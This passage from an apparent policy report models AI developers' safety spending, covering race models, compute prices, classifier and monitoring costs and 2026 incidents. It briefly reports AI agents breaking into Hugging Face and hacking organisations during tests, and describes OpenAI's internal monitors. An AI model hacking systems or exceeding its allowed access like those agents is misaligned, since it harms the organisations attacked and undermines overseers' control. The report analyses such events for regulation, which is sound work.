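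In Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, the best level of spending first rises with vulnerability and then falls to zero, because very exposed data costs too much to protect. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, security is worth buying only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Low spending on a hazard can therefore mean either that the developer considers the hazard minor or that it has given up on reducing it. The regulator should ask for test results before assuming that the developer considers the hazard minor.

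### How a developer earns money from safety

The one-hazard example left out revenue. In Tsoy's model, safety can bring in revenue even for a developer that pays nothing when its AI misbehaves. Suppose competing travel agencies use one provider's AI model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Tsoy solves these steps in reverse order because everyone acts with the later steps in mind.

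At the last step, an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs per booking, so it can sell more. That gives it a target for the total amount of safety data behind its chatbot:

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the accident cost that training can prevent, A is how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per booking rises, and λ is the price of a data point. The agency counts the provider's training towards this target, adjusted for how well that training suits the agency's own work, and buys only the remainder.

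A safer model also reduces the training the agency has to buy, which adds to the gain the provider shares through its fee. Suppose the provider gets half of the gain, charges a flat subscription, and has data that transfers moderately well to the agencies' work (ρ = ½ in Tsoy's notation). As long as the agencies still add training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise everyone's joint profit. Per-token fees increase the shortfall.

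Competition makes each agency aim above the level that is best for the industry, because an agency with lower accident costs takes some business from its rivals, which benefits that agency but not the industry. If β is 1 and the agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), two agencies would each aim for 1.3 times the level that is best for the industry, and five would each aim for 1.9 times that level.

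More competitors do not always mean more safety. In the same example, the agencies' target is about 20% lower with five agencies than with two, because each agency sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. The industry's best level falls faster than this target.

Tsoy finds that competition between providers would lower fees in this model without changing safety investment. An agency that could switch providers at some cost would have a stronger bargaining position, but it would gain the same amount from one more unit of safety.

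### Audits, fines and subsidies in Tsoy's model

Suppose each agency's target is 100 units of safety training, of which the provider supplies 40 and the agency buys 60. If auditors make the provider supply 70, the agency buys only 30 and its chatbot is no safer. Auditing the provider raises the total only if the auditors require it to supply more than 100 units. A regulator who measured only the provider's effort would record a large improvement even though the chatbot customers use was no safer.

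A minimum standard for the agencies' finished chatbots avoids this problem, though it too has no effect if set below 100 units. If the regulator requires 120, the total rises to 120 and the provider invests at least as much as before. The agencies' costs also rise, and they would stop using the model if the standard were strict enough.

Fines for accidents raise b, the cost that training can prevent. If β is 1, doubling b raises the target by 41%. Fines also reduce profits, and fines for accidents that training cannot prevent have little other effect. It makes little difference whom the regulator fines. In an extension of the model, Tsoy moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider. The provider recovers the money by charging higher fees, and safety stays the same.

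A subsidy lowers the price of safety training, but it has to go to whoever buys the last unit. When the agencies buy 60 units themselves, a subsidy to them raises the total, while a subsidy to the provider mostly replaces training the agencies would have bought. If the agencies buy nothing, only the subsidy to the provider works. Subsidies increase safety and profits, but they need public money.

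In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety rules can make products less safe. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes it to their simpler cost curve and to the absence of bargaining and customer competition. Neither model has been checked against developers' behaviour, so a regulator cannot rule the effect out.

Besides leaving out catastrophes, Tsoy's analysis assumes that the agencies are alike, that the AI model does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers, although an appendix adds it. The analysis also assumes that more safety training never makes the AI model less useful, and includes no release date, so a provider cannot gain by finishing first.

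### Races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first and wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

Three numbers determine how much safety the teams choose. The first is the number of teams, n. The second is μ, the maximum capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so capability matters more than haste when μ is large. The third is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

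Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The two are equal when

s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each of the five teams is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. If enmity falls to 0.5, the five teams choose 0.4.

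Information makes this race more dangerous. If each team learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. If each also knows the other's, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead. Its safety effort then depends on the size of its lead, and the race is most dangerous when it is close. People may react to their position in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave individuals a choice between safe and unsafe development and, as its title indicates, links unsafe choices to falling behind.

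More recent work complicates the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The models probably disagree because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, while firms that hope to restrain each other over time need to see what the other is doing. The older model is therefore not enough reason for a regulator to treat secrecy between developers as a safety measure.

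### When developers use up cheaper safety

In the one-hazard example, cheaper safety always lowered the expected loss, but in a race it may not. Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model in which developers trade safety against performance, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains its main result. A breakthrough that makes a given AI model safer lets developers release a more capable and riskier one, and rivalry encourages them to. This reaction, called risk compensation, can cancel the breakthrough's entire safety benefit.

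Suppose the example developer buys 322 units at the halved price, which reduces its expected private loss to $100m. If a rival's progress then leads the developer to release a model twice as dangerous without adding safety, its expected loss returns to $200m. A regulator counting safety units would still record a 76% improvement. Counting units is better than counting dollars, but the regulator also has to measure the risk of the released model.

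Safer techniques reduce risk when developers already build the most capable models they can afford, because those developers cannot respond by pushing performance further. In this model, small safety improvements therefore help most when developers care little about safety, since such developers are already at that limit. Modeling Cooperation considers the extreme case, in which a safety breakthrough increases total risk, highly unlikely in practice.

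Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when compute gets cheaper. Their developers divide compute between performance and safety, and whoever has more performance is more likely to win. The safety that a developer gets is

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

where performance itself grows with compute to the power β (a different β from the one in Tsoy's formula). If θ is positive, a more capable model is harder to make safe. For identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, and raises it if θ is smaller.

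Suppose α and β are both ½, and cheaper compute leads every developer to double the compute it puts into each use. If θ is ½, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 1½, they fall by 16%, even though safety compute has doubled and its share of the total has not changed.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a small compute subsidy to one developer can make everyone less safe, while a very large one lets that developer get so far ahead of its rivals that it can concentrate on safety. This differs from Tsoy's result partly because developers can use compute to get ahead or to improve safety, while Tsoy's subsidy pays only for safety training. A regulator who uses subsidies should tie them to safety work. Jensen and colleagues tested their results numerically over many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

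### Why the models disagree about competition

The predictions are opposite because extra safety helps a firm against its rivals in one case and hurts it in the other. Extra safety lowers a travel agency's costs and helps it win customers, so the agency has more reason to buy safety when rivalry is stronger. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, extra safety slows a team down, so stronger rivalry encourages the team to cut it.

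In the decision rule, this is the sign of the revenue effect. For the one-hazard example, the developer's choice changes as follows.

| Effect of one more dollar of safety on revenue | Safety spending |
|---|---|
| Gains 50 cents | $322m |
| Gains 20 cents | $228m |
| None | $183m |
| Loses 20 cents | $147m |
| Loses 50 cents | $102m |

If stronger competition raises the effect from 20 cents to 50 cents, spending rises by $94m where safety attracts customers and falls by $45m where it drives them to a rival.

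The same developer can have a commercial reason to do some safety work and skip other safety work. Business customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, so training that prevents it probably helps sales. Testing for rare dangers can delay a release by months, and few customers would notice if the developer skipped it. A regulator should therefore assess each safety measure separately, and expect competition to most reduce time-consuming work on rare harms.

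Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would not remove the pressure to race. Suppose the example developer bore the full harm to society but still lost 20 cents of revenue to rivals for every dollar it spent on safety. It would spend $607m on safety, less than the $644m that is best for society, because it would count the lost revenue as a cost even though rivals gain that revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly separates the harm a developer imposes on others from the contest itself.

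### What a regulator can observe

Some of the numbers in these models come from ordinary business records. Others are assumptions, and a regulator should label them as such.

| What the models need | Where a regulator could get it |
|---|---|
| Price of a unit of safety | Bills and payroll, plus an estimate of what scarce chips would have earned elsewhere |
| Number of customers and how similar they are | Sales records and evidence of buyers switching |
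| Provider's share of the gain from a safer model | Contracts, with estimates of what customers save |
| Private loss without safety work | Claims and insurance quotes for common accidents, assumptions for rare ones |
| How fast safety work reduces the loss | Tests of one model with different amounts of safety training, assumptions beyond the tested range |
| Whether capability makes safety harder (θ) | Test results from successive models, though these are few |
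| Value of finishing first | Mostly assumption |
| Harm to society | Mostly assumption, especially for catastrophes |

The developer's current spending cannot fill these gaps. In the one-hazard example, $183m was the best choice for a developer with a private loss of $500m and a curve whose rate of decline is set by a parameter of 200. Developers with a loss of $625m and a parameter of 100, or a loss of $632m and a parameter of 400, would also spend $183m. If the harm to society is ten times the private loss in each case, the three developers should spend very different amounts.

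| Private loss without safety work | Rate | Spending now | Best spending for society | Spending if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $625m | 100 | $183m | $414m | $126m |
| $500m | 200 | $183m | $644m | $161m |
| $632m | 400 | $183m | $1,104m | $230m |

The last column shows how to tell them apart. When the price of safety work halves, the first two developers cut their spending by different amounts and the third raises it. A regulator who assumed a rate of 200 and then sees spending rise after a price cut should suspect that both the assumed rate and the resulting estimate of how much safety society needs are too low. The comparison works only if the private loss and the pressure from rivals stayed the same, so the regulator has to check for accidents, new laws and competing releases in the same period.

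## What has changed developers' safety effort so far

The models in the last section predict that a developer will invest more in safety when accidents cost it more, and less when compute becomes scarce. Their predictions differ on the effect of competition. All three conditions changed in 2026, often within weeks of each other, so a regulator can see how developers acted but will find it harder to tell which change they were reacting to.

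### The July 2026 incidents

An accident usually raises a developer's estimate of what it stands to lose. In the one-hazard example, if the expected private loss without any safety work doubles to $1bn, the developer's best level of safety spending rises from $183m to $322m.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents by 18 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

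In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to a company post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

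The incidents are the most likely cause, because both companies acted within weeks. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, argues that the company fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, OpenAI's safety effort will jump after each accident, and a regulator who measures it just afterwards will overestimate the usual level.

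OpenAI's research chief has reportedly said that the company also moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety. For the example developer, that would be $500m to $1bn if the percentage applies to all compute, or $300m to $600m if it applies only to research compute. Even an extra $300m would nearly double its $360m of safety compute.

There are two reasons not to treat the figure as a lasting increase. First, a developer that pauses training has idle chips, which safety teams can use until training resumes while taking almost nothing from other projects. Second, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, the company adds 5% to 10% to its compute in two to four weeks, so it could have transferred that share of its chips and still had as much compute for everything else as it had a month earlier.

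Pressure from staff and the public is another possible cause. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and postponed his company's share sale until 2027, citing safety. Coxon resigned after the August pauses, so his resignation cannot explain them, but it may explain some of what followed. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes an Anthropic safety employee who would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving AI. A developer that fears losing such employees has a commercial reason to spend more on safety.

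The models were also improving quickly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives as its first reason for slowing down that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). More capable models can do more damage, so a developer might have raised its safety effort that summer even without an accident.

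Economists would normally separate these causes by comparing developers that had an accident with those that did not. That comparison is nearly impossible here because four of the largest developers disclosed incidents within nine weeks.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the files that hold what it has learned). According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. If so, the delay was a response to expected future harm, and a regulator should not count it as an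 effect of the July incidents.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. If the outside estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic were correct, the second group would increase the total by more than 80%. Anthropic disputes that estimate, and if it had 400 safety staff, the increase would be about 25%. By moving these people, Anthropic gives up what they would have achieved in their old teams.

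*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, is sceptical of the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the original November date, and the company itself will decide when the security work is good enough. It had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, before its shares began trading. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two updated models on 9 November. But the newsletter accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

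Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether the delay was costly. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors already knew about a delay from the prospectus, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the company's delays costly and reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

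Anthropic also adopted a standing rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

The rule sets the developer back by much less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes capability research 20% faster, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets the developer back 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would set it back 15 days. Safety and security research is exempt, so safety researchers have better tools than capability researchers for two weeks. This makes safety research slightly more productive relative to capability research, provided that the company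 draws the line between the two honestly.

### Competition

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on independent tests. OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to the language models behind the chatbot, according to ten current and former employees interviewed for a February 2026 Financial Times report (republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing credits, and those who worked on other kinds of model often got none, or too few to test their ideas.

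Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute and investment. The employees' account and his claim about compute could both be true. A fall from 75% of compute to 55%, for example, would be a large cut but would still leave long-term research with the majority.

Competition may not have been the main reason either, and a company with no rivals might have made the same choice. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models, left after the company refused him more staff and compute, but people familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach. Brockman, interviewed by Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, defended the concentration on language models as the right technical bet.

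Long-term research is also broader than safety research. The report's closest evidence on safety is the departure of Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said that her mission to protect the mental health of users who became attached to the chatbot was "impossible". This suggests that safety work suffered, but nobody has published how much compute or how many staff her team had before and after the code red.

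In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. An executive quoted by Semafor said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", while a board member said the company wanted more flexible responses than an automatic stop. The pledge was about future conduct, so dropping it did not necessarily reduce the company's safety effort at the time. Anthropic has since paused or delayed training at least twice.

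Some evidence suggests that competition can also increase safety effort. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. In September OpenAI promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, shortly after Anthropic had done so. Amodei has an obvious interest in giving this account, and a promise is easier to make than to carry out. But the evidence fits the earlier finding that competition encourages safety measures that customers or recruits can see.

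The size of a developer's lead may also affect its safety effort. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it did not want to start a race. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, when Amodei believed the company was several months ahead. In November, with rivals closer, he described a six-week delay as very substantial. Armstrong and colleagues' race model would predict such shrinking delays for a developer whose lead is shrinking. But these are three decisions by one company, and delaying a release is different from delaying a training run.

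### The shadow price of compute

Suppose the example developer can rent as many chips as it wants at $2 an hour. If it moves a chip-hour to safety, it can replace it for $2, so the rental price is the true cost. But suppose no more chips are available this year, and the best project the developer has to give up would have earned $5 per chip-hour. Each chip-hour moved to safety then costs the developer $5, although its accounts still record $2. Its $360m of safety compute, which is 180 million chip-hours, would cost it $900m in lost profit.

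The difference has a large effect in the one-hazard example. We assume that compute makes up 64% of the price of a unit of safety, as it does in the developer's whole safety budget, and that the developer cannot replace chips with staff.

| Cost of a chip-hour | Price of a unit of safety | Units bought | Private loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.00m | 183 | $200m |
| $2.60 | $1.19m | 148 | $239m |
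| $5.00 | $1.96m | 48 | $393m |

The middle row shows a 30% rise in price, about as much as Epoch had seen in rental prices by May 2026. A regulator who used that rise to predict the developer's behaviour would expect the developer to buy about a fifth less safety. If the shadow price were $5, the developer would actually buy nearly three quarters less. The regulator could easily recognise this error, because the developer would cut safety far more than its chip bills seemed to justify.

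Epoch reports a deal that suggests how high compute prices can go. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15bn a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. If all the money were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per chip-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume. The real price is lower because the deal includes other chips, but Epoch suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

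Developers can still bid chips away from other users, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But contracts take time, so a developer can be short of chips for months even while others hold most of the world's supply. Epoch calculates that the two companies would use about 80% within five years if they started at 20% and their use kept growing a third faster than the world total. They could then no longer grow by outbidding others, and the shadow price would depend on how fast factories can make chips.

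Rationing inside a company shows that the shadow price of compute is above the rental price. OpenAI, for example, rations compute through a system of credits. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a summary of an interview, reports Brockman saying that the company lacks the compute to support its two top priorities at once, a personal assistant and an AI agent for difficult work. A regulator could ask a developer which requests for compute it refused and how much value their sponsors expected. Sponsors exaggerate, so these values would be an upper limit on the shadow price, while the highest rent the developer recently paid is a reasonable lower limit.

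### Safety's share as compute grows

Growth in total compute could raise or lower the share spent on safety. A test for dangerous abilities may need about the same compute however many chips the developer owns, so testing's share tends to shrink. Compute for monitoring tends to grow about as fast as use of the agents it covers. Compute for training models to behave well may need to grow faster than total compute as models become more capable.

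Suppose the example developer's research compute quadruples each year. If its safety compute only triples each year, safety's share falls from 6% to 4.5% after one year and 3.4% after two, even though the safety teams then have nine times as much compute as they started with. If safety compute instead grows fivefold, the share rises to 7.5% after one year.

A regulator cannot tell from the available figures which of these is happening. Anthropic's 6% covers one week, and OpenAI's 20% from 2023 was a promise rather than a measurement. To find the trend, a regulator would need monthly chip-hours for safety and for all research, under one definition, from several developers and for at least two years. It would also need to know when each developer was short of chips, or it could mistake a temporary shortage for a lasting change in priorities.

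### Cheaper classifiers

The best-measured change has come from technology. A misuse classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that theirs added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve customers and increased the model's refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

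A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less compute. Every conversation gets a very light check, which partly reuses calculations the main model has already made, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic put the added compute at about 1%, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. The paper's claim of a fortyfold saving compares the new design with an intermediate version that used more compute, so a regulator should not divide 23.7% by 40.

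The example developer spends $4bn a year on customer inference. A safeguard on all traffic would have cost it $948m with the first design, more than its entire safety budget, and would cost about $40m with the second. A regulator who relied on the 2025 paper would overestimate the compute cost of a classifier standard in 2026 more than twentyfold.

How developers responded to the lower cost is less clear. Anthropic already ran classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so it did not wait for the cheaper design. The saving also did not remove the other costs of misuse. Tech Trenches reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was holding back some newer models until its classifiers improved. For those models, the main cost of the safeguard is lost sales, which the overhead figure leaves out.

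### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can do safety research, the price of that research should fall as well. In the Anthropic demonstration described earlier, compute cost $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, the $200m that the example developer spends on safety staff would buy nearly nine million agent-hours.

A regulator should not cut its cost estimates in proportion, because the agents had a problem with a clear numerical score and could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Much safety research has no such score, and people must first decide whether a result means anything. The demonstration also gives little information about what it costs to have people choose the problem and check the answers.

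AI also speeds up capability research. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. If agents speed up both kinds of research equally, safety research gains no advantage in the competition for chips, and it may be worse off because agents give capability teams another profitable use for compute. Constantin reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

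Security work is more encouraging. Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI-driven searches were uncovering problems on a similar scale across the industry. AI probably led to more repairs by making searches cheaper. But the company was also moving staff to security, so the number does not measure the effect of AI alone.

### Airlines and nuclear plants

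Older industries have much longer records. Nancy Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that airlines with lower operating margins had higher rates of accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller carriers.

A shortage of cash could explain the link between airlines' low profits and accidents, since an airline can postpone some maintenance and training without passengers noticing. Bad management could also cause both. The link is a reason to watch smaller AI developers, which have less money in reserve. It is less relevant to Anthropic, which announced its training delay days after raising $81bn from its share sale.

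In the US nuclear industry, by contrast, safety did not deteriorate at reactors that regulated utilities sold to independent companies, and by some measures it improved. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) reached this conclusion by comparing safety records before and after the sales with those of reactors that had not changed hands. The utilities had sold about half of the country's commercial reactors after states opened their electricity markets to competition, and some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

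The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that sales and consolidation increased operating performance by about 10%, mostly through shorter outages. An owner who sells electricity at market prices gains from preventing faults that would stop the plant, and many of those faults are also safety problems.

As with AI developers, this incentive does much less to prevent a rare catastrophe. We cannot tell from Hausman's data on minor events whether the risk of a meltdown changed. The reactors also had a federal safety regulator with inspectors on site throughout, so her result supports competition under strong supervision, which AI developers do not yet have.

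### Which directions and sizes are known

| Change | Effect on safety effort | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Increases, at least temporarily | Pauses of two weeks to several weeks, lasting effect unknown |
| Stronger competition | Depends on the measure, probably falls for slow work that customers cannot see | Unknown |
| Scarcer compute | Falls, according to theory | Unknown |
| More total compute | Unknown | Unknown |
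| Cheaper classifiers | More protection for the same money, but spending may fall | Overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1%, change in use unknown |
| Automated research | Unknown, because capability research also gets cheaper | Unknown |

Only the fall in classifier overhead has been measured well, and it measures the drop in compute needed to run classifiers, not how much more safety developers supply as a result. A regulator who needs to predict that increase has no reliable percentage to use, and should calculate the result for a low, a middle and a high response from developers.

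Anthropic's next training run could improve on that. When pretraining starts, the chips left idle by the delay will have a profitable use again. If safety's share of research compute then drops back to about 6%, any increase during the delay came mostly from idle capacity. If the share stays higher for several months under the same definition, the company has probably changed its priorities. A regulator can run this test only if it asks for weekly chip-hour data before the run begins.

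## Costing a standard item by item

A regulator can work out what a particular standard would make developers buy, even if it cannot predict how much safety they will choose to supply. To estimate the cost, it lists everything the standard requires, multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the results. It then has to subtract the cost of whatever the developer would have done without the standard.

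Suppose a standard requires the example developer to monitor its most powerful models whenever they run inside the company, test each major model before release, hire an outside auditor once a year and report to the regulator. The developer releases one major model a year, and testing delays its release by six weeks.

### Listing and pricing the duties

The list of duties should record how often each one recurs, which can vary widely within a single law. Under California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, developers with revenue above $500m must review their published safety framework every year and send the state a summary of the risks from internal model use every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must also publish a report before each major release,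 and report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

For the example developer, the list looks like this.

| Duty | What it uses | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% extra compute on $1.5bn of internal inference | Yearly | $300m |
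| Tests before release | Staff, compute and outside evaluators | Each model | $30m |
| Audit | Outside auditor, and staff to answer questions | Yearly | $10m |
| Setting up reporting | Staff | Once | $4m |
| Routine reporting | Staff | Yearly | $6m |
| Release delay | Six weeks at $50m a week | Each model | $300m |
| Total in the first year | | | $650m |

The cost of each line is the sum of its quantities multiplied by their prices. The tests, for instance, take 20 staff for a year at $500,000 each, 7.5 million chip-hours at $2 each and $5m of outside evaluation. The monitoring line covers only compute, so a team of 30 people to answer alerts would add $15m.

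The "how often" column matters when the developer changes its release schedule. If it released two major models in the second year, the standard would cost $976m, because the tests and the delay would each happen twice. A regulator who carried the $650m forward would underestimate the cost by a third.

Some costs arise only after an incident. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably used $4m to $15m of compute to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. One investigation of that size would add at most about 2% to the total.

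Regulators can easily overestimate what internal model use costs a developer if they rely on customer prices. OpenAI's figure of over $600 a day for its median researcher's AI use, for example, reflects the prices customers pay. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*, in October 2025 the company kept about 70% of its revenue after paying to run its models for paying users. At that margin, $600 of usage costs OpenAI about $180 to provide.

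The example developer spends 20 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue, so its $1.5bn of internal inference would be worth $7.5bn at customer prices. A regulator who applied the 20% overhead to that figure would estimate the cost of monitoring at $1.5bn instead of $300m. Checking the developer's budget would reveal the mistake, since $7.5bn is more than the developer spends on all research compute.

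If the developer is short of chips and the shadow price is $5 per chip-hour, as in the earlier example, monitoring would cost $750m. But part of that price may be profit the developer loses because it has fewer chips for training and releases a model later. If the regulator added the cost of that delay separately, it would count the loss twice.

### OpenAI's 20% overhead

The 20% in the example comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), which estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Lightweight detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute.

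OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August it also required monitoring for any other use of its Astra model with tools. By October OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

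Xataka, a Spanish technology site, points out that the 20% overhead does not mean OpenAI spends 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the overhead correctly but then loosely describes it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". For the example developer, monitoring costs $300m, which is 5% of its research compute and 3% of all its compute. Spending 20% of all its compute would cost $2bn, nearly seven times as much.

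Even in a monitored training run, the overhead applies to only part of the work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the developer then uses the results to update the model. If the attempts take 60% of the run's compute, a 20% overhead on them adds 12% to the cost of the run.

OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and the figure is an early estimate from one company. A regulator should ask, for each kind of work, how many chip-hours were monitored and how many the monitoring used. It should also expect the percentage to change, since the overhead of misuse classifiers fell sharply within a year.

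*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. The cost therefore falls first on OpenAI's investors or its other projects. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute", which suggests that other projects bear at least some of the cost. OpenAI could recover the money later by raising its general prices, which would change who pays for the monitoring but not how much compute it uses.

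### What a delay costs

A delay costs the developer the extra profit that the new model would have earned over the old one, which stays on sale. The example developer has revenue of about $385m a week, and the estimate assumes that the new model would add $50m a week in profit. Because the developer spends a fifth of its revenue on inference, this would take about $62.5m a week in extra sales, an increase of 16%, which a regulator can check against earlier launches. A six-week delay would then cost $300m. If the regulator counted all revenue over those six weeks instead, it would overstate the cost at $2.3bn.

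The developer loses the full $300m only if the next model arrives on its original date. If the developer postpones the next model by six weeks too, the first one still sells for a full year and earns the same $2.6bn, only later. At an interest rate of 10%, receiving $2.6bn six weeks late costs about $30m. Each later model that is also delayed adds a similar cost, until the developer catches up with its original schedule.

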